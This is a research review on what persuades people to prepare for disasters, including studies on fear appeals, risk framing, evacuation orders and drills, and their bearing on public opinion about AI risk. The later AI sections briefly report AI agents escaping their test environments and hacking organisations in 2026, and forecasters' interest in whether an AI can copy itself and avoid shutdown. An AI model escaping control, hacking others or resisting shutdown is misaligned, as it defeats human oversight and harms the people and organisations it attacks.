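This model left out how much danger people thought they were in, which the same research team tested separately with data from the same survey. Bourque, Regan and colleagues (2013) found in *An Examination of the Effect of Perceived Risk on Preparedness Behavior* that perceived risk had no significant direct effect on preparation. It affected preparation mostly through people's knowledge, their belief that the steps were effective and their search for information. On average, people had taken only one of the four steps they thought effective, according to *Increasing risk perception alone won't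 improve preparedness*, a summary by START, the terrorism research consortium that ran the survey.

A sense of danger can still matter. If worry leads a woman to look up advice, and the advice leads her to store water, the worry contributed even though it had no direct effect. Bourque suggests that people need some minimum sense of risk before they consider preparing at all, and that raising it further achieves little by itself. The team's 2011 article in the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Journal of Hazard Mitigation and Risk Assessment* overstates the case by listing perceived risk among factors that hardly matter after controlling for information, because perceived risk may have its effect through information.

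A randomised trial in Los Angeles County gives better evidence of cause. David Eisenman and colleagues (2009) assigned 231 Latino residents either to receive preparedness advice by post or to attend a small discussion led by a health worker from their own community. Three months later they questioned 187 of them again. Among those who had no emergency water at the start, 93% of the discussion group now had some, compared with 67% of the postal group. Among those who had no family communication plan at the start, 70% of the discussion group now had one, compared with 42% of the postal group.

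Both groups received practical advice, so the difference shows the value of discussing it with someone. The post may have worked too, but the trial had no group that received nothing for comparison. Participants also reported their own preparations, and those who had met the health worker may have been more eager to make a good impression.

### Earthquake advice in California

California ran a much larger campaign of this kind after the US Geological Survey (USGS) announced in the 1980s that a moderate earthquake was likely near the small town of Parkfield by 1993. The state mailed more than 122,000 households a brochure describing the forecast, the likely damage and what to do.

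Mileti and Fitzpatrick (1992) surveyed three of the communities at risk. People who received the information and then had it reinforced, by further messages or by what others were doing, went looking for more. Perceived risk affected their actions only through this search. Mileti and Peek, in *Understanding Individual and Social Characteristics in the Promotion of Household Disaster Preparedness*, add that 80% of respondents expected the earthquake but only about a third thought it would harm them, their family or their property. (It came in 2004, 11 years late.)

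The larger test followed the Loma Prieta earthquake of October 1989, which damaged the San Francisco Bay Area. Scientists then estimated a 67% chance of another large earthquake there within 30 years. On 9 September 1990, the region's Sunday newspapers carried an insert called "The Next Big Earthquake in the Bay Area May Come Sooner Than You Think". USGS and its partners used it to warn readers not to assume the "big one" was over and to explain how to prepare.

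Researchers sent questionnaires to 1,309 households in eight counties and received 806 usable replies, according to the data record for *Bay Area Project Citizen Survey, 1992 (1099AV1)* (Mileti, 1992). Many people reported acting after they read an insert about earthquake risk. Mileti and Peek say people acted because the insert told them about specific steps and reinforced things they had already heard. In *The Role of Searching in Shaping Reactions to Earthquake Risk Information*, Mileti and Darlington (1997) found that people's motives and social position explained little of what they did, and suggest that new information creates uncertainty, which leads people to look for more information before they decide.

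These results are encouraging, but the insert went to the whole region, so the survey had no comparison group. The insert's readers had also lived through a destructive earthquake 11 months earlier. Wood and colleagues describe living through a disaster as possibly the strongest motive to prepare, though one that fades within about two years. Some readers would surely have bolted down their water heaters without the insert. USGS's *Pay a Little Now, or a Lot Later* (1995) credits the forecast behind the insert with spurring companies and government agencies to reduce their likely losses, but USGS is judging its own work.

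Mileti and Peek acknowledge that few studies have measured whether hazard education changes what people do outside an emergency. They describe one useful study from 1992, in which an American Red Cross staff member compared 60 slides of disaster damage with 60 slides without damage. A few images of destruction early in a presentation helped. But when a speaker explained how to prepare while showing wrecked buildings, people remembered the wreckage better than the advice, and repeated pictures of damage led some to believe that nothing could be done.

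### Frightening people

A fear appeal describes the harm that may come to people who ignore a recommendation. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, covering about 27,000 people. On average, people who received the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who did not, which places the typical recipient above about 61% of the other group.

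The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger (0.43, compared with 0.21). Such a message can build response efficacy, self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry out the action) or both. A warning about house fires might build response efficacy by saying that smoke alarms save lives, and self-efficacy by saying that anyone can fit one in five minutes.

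Efficacy matters because frightened people who see no way to remove the danger can only reduce their fear, for instance by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of ways to encourage vaccination, warns that frightening health messages can cause risk denial and inattention, perhaps especially among the people at greatest risk.

A fear appeal seems to have backfired in one experiment. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts that when Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, the parents became more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals generally backfire and found none, so they can backfire but probably don't often.

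The larger problem is that the average of 0.29 combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and most of the messages were about health, not disasters. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people were vaccinated. Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without frightening content, and any difference in vaccination rates between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

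An older field experiment also found no effect on behaviour. In the early 1970s, Leon Robertson and colleagues studied an American town where neighbouring homes received television through two separate cables. For nine months, only the homes on one cable saw a series of advertisements for seat belts, some of which showed the effects of injuries. Observers recorded which drivers wore belts, used number plates to match them to their homes, and found no difference in belt use between the two groups.

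Experts still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long argument that also divides institutions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. Part of the disagreement may come from which outcome studies measure, since fear appeals do better in studies of what people intend to do than in studies of what they do.

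Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear works better for a single action than for a repeated one. A tetanus injection is a single action, so the flipchart should have had a good chance of working. Wearing a seat belt has to become a habit, so the advertisements' failure is less surprising.

Tests of whether fear increases disaster preparedness are weaker still. Ross (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Efficacy and Threat-Based Messaging on Emergency Preparedness*, measured people's sense of threat and efficacy, then asked which of two fact sheets would be more likely to make them prepare. The results gave the theory limited support, and choosing a fact sheet doesn't show that someone will prepare. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* used a hypothetical hurricane. The best predictors of whether people said they would leave were believing that leaving would protect them and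 believing that they could get hurt at home. This is consistent with the finding about efficacy, but this study also didn't measure what people actually did.

### Stating a risk over decades

A danger that is unlikely in any one year can be likely over a lifetime. If the chance each year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A house's flood risk is easier to ignore when it is stated as a 1% chance each year than as the equivalent 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage.

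In experiments published in 2006, Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher told some people the risk of a flood over one year and others the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years. Those told about the longer period thought the situation was more dangerous. In *Effects of risk framing on earthquake risk perception* (2015), Henrich, McClure and Crozier tested five equivalent descriptions of the earthquake risk to an imaginary city. One was 1,600 deaths in 500 years and another was a 10% chance of 1,600 deaths in 50 years. Both average 3.2 deaths a year. People recognised the risk best when they read how many deaths to expect over a lifetime.

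These studies measured beliefs, but Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther (2020) came closer to measuring behaviour. In their six experiments, participants decided whether to insure against a loss, with real money at stake. People bought more insurance when they saw the risk stated over a longer period. The effect lasted through repeated rounds, in which participants mostly saw no disaster. This is promising, because in real life people tend to drop their cover after years without a flood. Still, buying insurance in a game takes one click and doesn't compete with household expenses such as rent.

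The right period for stating a risk depends on the decision. A 30-year figure suits a family choosing a house to stay in, but would mislead a student renting for a year. The Bay Area insert gave a 67% chance over 30 years, which is about 3.6% a year if the risk is constant. Mileti and Peek doubt that such figures motivate many people on their own, because people tend to think a disaster either will or won't happen to them.

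### Correcting beliefs about growth

In March 2020, known coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three online studies that month to find out whether Americans understood this and whether correcting them would change their opinions. They published the results as *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*.

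In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They therefore underestimated growth by about 46%, even though they didn't think the outbreak was small. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did.

In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people often imagine steady growth, but that cases kept doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely, and they were more supportive of social distancing than participants who had not read the explanation.

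In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Cases would double five times in that period, multiplying the starting number by 32. In half the conditions, participants estimated only the final figure, while in the other half they also gave an estimate for every three days along the way. Those who went step by step gave final estimates 173% higher, and they too were more supportive of distancing and lockdowns. A statistical test suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the difference in support.

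If the explanations had no effect, differences in support this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 in the second study and one in 40 in the third. That is reasonable evidence of some effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was large. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that short educational prompts also reduced the bias and raised approval of restrictions in Germany.

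Earlier researchers had found exponential growth bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suspect their attempt succeeded because the virus was frightening and constantly in the news. If so, the same three sentences might do little to correct the bias when people seldom think about the danger.

Neither team's result shows that anyone stayed at home. But support is still useful when the protection is a public rule, because a government can impose and enforce a lockdown more easily if people agree with it. The correction also becomes misleading once growth slows.

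### Official orders and the neighbours' example

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of responses to actual hurricane warnings and 11 in which people said what they would do in an imaginary hurricane. Official warnings, other people's behaviour, living in a risk area or a mobile home, and expecting severe personal harm were all consistently linked to evacuating, while demographic differences mattered less.

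*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) gives detailed figures from an earlier version with 35 real and 11 imaginary cases. The figures are average correlations with evacuating, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | Real hurricanes | Imaginary hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning or order | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Seeing friends or neighbours leave | 0.32 | Not studied |
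| Living in a risk area | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Expecting flood damage | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Strength of the hurricane | 0.07 | 0.31 |

If half of all households received an order and half of all households left, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that 68% of those with an order left, compared with 32% of those without one.

Officials issue evacuation orders where the danger is greatest, so some people who received one would have left anyway. But living in a risk area had a much weaker link to leaving than receiving an order did, so location probably doesn't explain the whole difference. All eight studies that examined the correlation for friends and neighbours found a significant link, but it has a similar weakness, because people who live near each other face the same storm and often hear the same order.

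Huang's surveys after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita linked official warnings to evacuation among people who expected similar damage. This fits Lindell and Perry's point that people can act on an order they trust without being given an explanation.

People asked about imaginary hurricanes said they would respond mainly to the storm's strength and much less to official warnings. People in real hurricanes did the opposite, so the questionnaires would have misled emergency managers on this point. The comparison rests on only two imaginary-hurricane studies of storm strength and four of warnings, and real and imaginary hurricanes gave similar results for 10 of the 17 factors that Huang and colleagues compared. Intentions can be a fair guide to behaviour, but nobody knows in advance which ones will be.

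Officials sometimes hold back an evacuation order because they fear that a needless evacuation will make people ignore the next order. Mensour (2024), in *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane*, interprets the meta-analysis as easing this concern. In Huang's earlier version of the meta-analysis, the average effect of a past needless evacuation on whether people left was close to zero (−0.06). But four of the five studies behind that average found that people who had evacuated needlessly were less likely to leave, so the concern may be justified in some places.

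### Two volcanoes

On 13 November 1985 the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and melted part of its ice cap. Mudflows ran down the valleys and buried the town of Armero about two and a half hours later. They killed more than 20,000 of its roughly 29,000 people, although high ground was within walking distance.

Scientists had completed a hazard map about five weeks earlier, and it showed Armero in the path of mudflows. A mudflow had covered the same site in 1845. But some officials and business leaders called the map alarmist, and nobody had decided who would order an evacuation or on what evidence. When ash fell on Armero that afternoon, local speakers on the radio told people to stay calm. The main eruption came after dark, during a storm that hid the mountain.

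The volcanologist Barry Voight, who reconstructed these events in 1990, blamed human error and indecision more than bad luck or poor science. In his account, the authorities did not want to bear the economic and political costs of an early evacuation or a false alarm, so they waited to be certain until it was too late. A better map would not have made them more willing to bear those costs.

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines began to steam in April 1991 after about 500 years of quiet. Many residents had never thought of it as a volcano, and some officials doubted the scientists. Philippine and American volcanologists showed them a video of what mudflows and pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash) do to people and buildings. The international volcanologists' association had commissioned it from the film-makers and volcanologists Maurice and Katia Krafft because of the Armero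 disaster. The scientists later credited the video with winning over many doubters.

Officials moved people out in stages as the volcano grew more active, and about 15,000 people left the American air base at Clark on 10 June. The largest eruption came on 15 June. A few hundred people died, most of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. The American and Philippine agencies estimate that the warnings saved at least 5,000 lives.

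It is tempting to conclude that a film works where a map fails, and a film probably is easier to grasp than coloured zones on paper. But the film was only one of many differences between the two cases:

- Pinatubo became more violent over ten weeks and produced several visible eruptions in the last few days, so doubters could see the danger growing. Ruiz had been restless for a year before its fatal night.
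- Scientists at Pinatubo had better instruments and used five alert levels, which told officials how close an eruption might be.
- The commanders at Clark could simply order their people to leave.
- Everyone in charge at Pinatubo knew what had happened at Armero.

Nobody compared villages that saw the film with villages that didn't, so the evidence for its effect is the judgement of the scientists who showed it. They were well placed to notice an effect but could not separate it from the effects of everything else that was happening.

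### Protection that needs little belief

Building codes protect people whether or not they worry about the danger. Florida adopted a strict statewide code after Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes in 1992. Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done (2018) estimated from ten years of insurance data that the code had reduced wind losses by up to 72%. Almost no studies of persuasion have measured a reduction in harm.

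Two earthquakes in early 2010 suggest how much construction matters. Haiti's had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed an estimated 230,000 people, according to Wood and colleagues. Chile's had a magnitude of 8.8 and released about 500 times as much energy, but it killed about 500 people. Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades, though these account for only part of the difference. It was also much richer, and its earthquake was centred off the coast, while Haiti's struck close to the capital.

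Laws can also change habits that persuasion has failed to change. After years of campaigns, only about 14% of American drivers wore seat belts in 1984. States then began to require them, and by 1987 the figure was about 42%.

The people who write building codes still have to believe in the danger. In an article on PreventionWeb, a political scientist who worked with the civil engineer Andrew Rohrman argues that politicians regulate the risks that voters worry about. San Francisco has strict rules for schools and hospitals, but a 50-storey tower there only has to meet the same strength requirement as a five-storey building. Codes also work slowly, since most apply only to new buildings.

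Drills need some cooperation, but they turn a decision into a habit, so that people don't have to judge the danger when they have only seconds. The schools of Kamaishi in Japan had practised running from tsunamis for several years before the disaster of March 2011. The wave killed about 1,000 of the city's 40,000 people, but only five of its roughly 2,900 primary and middle school pupils. About 70 pupils would have died at the citywide rate. The wave destroyed two schools that the official map had placed outside the danger zone, but their pupils had already run because their teachers had taught them not to rely on the map.

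Young people can run faster than the elderly, and the earthquake struck in the afternoon, when most pupils were with their teachers, so the drills don't fully explain the outcome. Researchers are also more likely to hear about schools where drills worked.

Defaults require the least effort from people because they apply unless someone opts out. American mobile phones receive emergency alerts unless the owner turns the alerts off, so a resident who has never thought about tornadoes still gets the warning. The best evidence that defaults change real decisions comes from car insurance. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose a cheaper policy that limited their right to sue after an accident. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that about 75% of drivers kept the full right to sue in Pennsylvania, where it was the default, but only about 20% chose it in New Jersey,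 where the limited policy was the default. Opinions about lawsuits are unlikely to differ enough between neighbouring states to explain that gap.

Defaults can enrol people in alerts or insurance, but people have to store water and move to high ground themselves. Advice and example remain the better-supported ways to encourage those preparations.

Persuasion and rules can also work together if officials act quickly. Mileti and Peek estimate that policymakers' interest in preventing losses typically lasts at most two or three months after a disaster. That can be long enough if a proposal is ready. In March 1933, an earthquake wrecked many schools in Long Beach, California, a few hours after the pupils had gone home. One month later, the state legislature passed a law requiring earthquake-resistant schools, which is still in force.

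## Do the same strategies change beliefs and preparation for AI?

Messages about AI can change what people believe and how much they worry, usually by a small amount. The experimental evidence that they change which policies people support is weaker, and no published experiment appears to show that a message made anyone prepare for advanced AI. Orders, rules and specific advice have the best record at getting people to prepare for other hazards, but they are hard to use for AI because often nobody knows what to tell people to do.

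### Headlines, dates and themes

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

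Those who read about the threat to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so their answers mixed ability with probability. Because the harms were catastrophes, someone could also give a high rating without knowing that AI can finish a day's programming.

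Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, a common criticism of such warnings. Every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the warnings might still divert funding or regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals can't show.

Telling people that AI will arrive sooner does not seem to alarm them more. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a description of expert predictions that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The description gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three descriptions together raised concern about unemployment,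 but not support for a basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 version significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible. Because the experiment tested three dates and several outcomes, one significant result could also be due to chance. Either way, the experiment gives campaigners no reason to think an earlier date will persuade more people.

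Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared message topics instead of dates. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction ranked lowest.

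This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks the messages without showing whether any of them works. Participants also didn't have to take any action, such as signing something. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore encourage private preparation more than campaigning, though the researchers were interested in campaigning.

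The ranking may also have changed, because it predates the incidents of 2026. In July and August of that year, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which liberals and conservatives rated a script moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

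Engagious gives no figures for this effect, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. In July, participants supported all six proposed safety rules, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Talks, videos and demonstrations

A longer and more personal argument can change people's estimates of the danger, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares presented the case from his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both before and after the talk estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

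The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and 61% of them chose the same range both times. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The study had no control group, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares did not ask attendees what they thought AI could do, or check later whether they had taken any action.

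Short videos can affect beliefs about what AI is like. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three videos about language models or none. Presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people thought the models had, such as having intentions or feeling tired. A video could easily make someone overrate these capacities without telling them anything about AI's ability to do a job.

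The most useful experiment would show people a current AI agent at work, or a graph of its growing time horizon, and then measure both their beliefs and their preparations. No published trial appears to have done this. Morabito and colleagues came closest with a test of stronger and weaker chatbots, in which participants' opinions didn't match how well they did on the tasks. A demonstration could also backfire if the AI fails at something easy, which Dreyfuss and Raux found makes people lose a lot of confidence in AI.

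Two registered trials may help answer this question. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, scheduled for June 2026, shows people one of three videos and records whether they sign up for training, which is an action rather than just an opinion. Fossett and colleagues' *Anticipating AI* (2026) is about how beliefs about AI progress affect decisions about learning. Neither registration includes results.

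### Arguments among forecasters

People who know the subject well are much harder to persuade. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. After months of debate, the median superforecaster still gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

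The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive exercise called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) gives their median answers:

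| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. "Powerful" AI meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The two groups agreed almost exactly about whether such AI would exist by 2100, so the sceptics were not dismissing what AI could eventually do. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

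Neither laziness nor misunderstanding explains the result, since both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Even the small movement owed something to outside events. Three of the six worried specialists who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4. (The project later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).)

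Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

An example from the institute shows why one answer can do so little. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, the sceptic will raise the estimate to 3.37%, and otherwise lower it to 0.41%. The two must average out to the present estimate:

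0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

By the institute's standards this is a highly informative question, yet even the alarming answer leaves the sceptic far below 20%.

Theory generally did not persuade the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. The worried group cared more about the results of AI safety research. Neither group would have changed its view much because of near-term economic effects or many measures of AI's abilities, though people argue about these constantly. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their controls, resemble the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people the same questions again.

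People may not need to agree on the probability to agree on policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Under the cost-loss rule, that is correct for any precaution that is worth its cost at 1%.

### Opinion before and after the warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 tested public opinion on a scale that no laboratory could. Annenberg's panel happened to interview largely the same people shortly before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, and again in the summer:

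| View | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation of AI is too weak | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI will be bad for the United States | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes could easily be due to chance. Only opposition to data centres clearly rose, and Mythos, a program that finds security flaws, is unlikely to be the reason. A data centre is a visible local project that residents can try to stop, whereas few of them could do anything about Mythos.

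A single poll taken after an event can give a misleading impression of change. In June, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, reported that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI. Without answers to the same question from March, we can't tell whether Mythos affected the result.

The September warnings were much more public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from that month in which about two-thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a moderate chance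 that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, and 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. Four days later, Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

Other figures suggest that opinion changed less than the headlines did. Almost the same share of adults thought AI was developing too fast in Pew's February survey and in the AP-NORC poll that the Associated Press reported in October. The two polls may not be strictly comparable, but a large change should still have shown up. Concern about extinction was already common in July 2023, when 70% of voters in a YouGov poll cited by Kestin and Soares agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

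Even a clear rise after September would not have shown what caused it. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's appeal came close together, soon after a summer of hacking incidents and during an election campaign in which data centres were an issue. Nearly everyone could have heard about all of them, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Pollsters could do better by interviewing a random part of their sample each day. If Coxon had resigned halfway through such a poll, they could fairly have compared people interviewed the day before with those interviewed the day after. They still could not have separated the effect of his warning from the effects of others published in the same few days.

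The release of ChatGPT may have changed officials' views on AI. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release. Republicans moved notably towards majority support for regulating AI, but many officials felt unprepared to make decisions about it.

There is no good evidence that public concern in 2026 led to preparation. The published poll results cover opinions, apart from Annenberg's figures on AI use. The share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer, but that could reflect school holidays, and using AI less is not obviously a way of preparing for it. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. The clearest preparation of the year was Anthropic's decision to let selected organisations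 repair their software first, which did not depend on public opinion.

### What people could actually do

Each strategy that has worked for other hazards has some counterpart for AI, though several are weak:

| Strategy | Closest version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and codes | Compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, safety standards for AI developers | No record of losses to show which rules work |
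| Official orders | An order to repair software or disconnect a system by a set date | Nothing comparable for households or for job losses |
| Specific advice and example | A family password against scams that imitate a relative's voice | Neighbours can't see that anyone has one |
| Frightening messages | An account of a real incident, followed by a step that would reduce the risk | For extinction, an individual has no such step |
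| Risk over a longer period | "10% in ten years" instead of "about 1% a year" | The figure is one person's judgement, not a flood record |
| Correcting straight-line thinking | The doubling time of AI's time horizon, worked through step by step | Untested, and the doubling time changes |
| Drills | A day's work with computers or AI agents switched off | Expensive, and easy to postpone |
| Defaults | Automatic security updates, and AI agents that start without access to payments | Companies may prefer more convenient settings |

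Fraud is the AI risk that households can do the most about. Since 2024 the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word, because a caller can now imitate a relative's voice. By the standards of disaster research this is good advice, because it is inexpensive, specific and clearly relevant to the danger. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a defense against manipulation. Some participants read a short general warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their views, and the warning gave them some protection.

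Advice about jobs is much less certain. A few months' savings would help after any layoff, but nobody can say with confidence which skills will stay valuable, so a worried employee who retrains may choose the wrong ones. No known household precaution would help against AI that escapes human control. A person can press politicians to act, but whether that helps depends on other people's decisions.

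A firm can install security updates quickly, keep backups that an attacker can't reach, and limit what its AI agents may do without approval. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has judged that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the autumn's attacks. Frightening warnings often lack this kind of assurance that precautions work. A firm can also try the newest models on its own work every few months, so that its managers don't rely on an outdated opinion.

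Governments have the most useful options, including screening rules, incident reports and emergency plans that don't depend on an exact forecast. But they struggle to find advice that is both informed and independent. The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them, and outside evaluators such as METR often depend on those companies for access.

The public has a similar problem. In the 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, the sources people trusted on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at nonprofits, but one in five people trusted nobody, as did about a quarter of those who knew most about AI's abilities. Hurricane warnings work partly because residents recognise the official who issues them and know what an order means. National cyber agencies play nearly the same role for hacking, but no official does so for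 job losses or loss of control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

### Warnings that fail

Research on tornadoes gives mixed evidence about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. False alarms could have a stronger effect for AI, because AI warnings have no long record of success and several company leaders have already predicted advances that did not arrive on time.

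When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, trust in the person who predicted it should fall further the more confident they were. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's estimate, taken as exactly 10%, is as likely to be right as the view that there is no danger at all. After ten years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that he was right only from 50% to 47%. If his estimate had been 90%, that probability would fall to 9%. Years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence against a low estimate, but the public may remember only that an expert said AI could kill everyone and it didn't.

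Warnings of extinction have a further problem. If one came true, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster, so the visible record of such warnings can contain only apparent false alarms. Forecasters could build a fairer record by also predicting when smaller events will happen, such as an evaluator first finding that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and by reporting their misses as prominently as their successes.

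In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told a randomly chosen group that AI able to replace a wide range of workers would arrive in 2026. Less than a month of 2026 is left, and AI has not replaced the teachers and nurses in their description. If they interviewed the same people in 2027, they could see whether that group trusted new warnings less than the people who had read that this AI would arrive in 2060.
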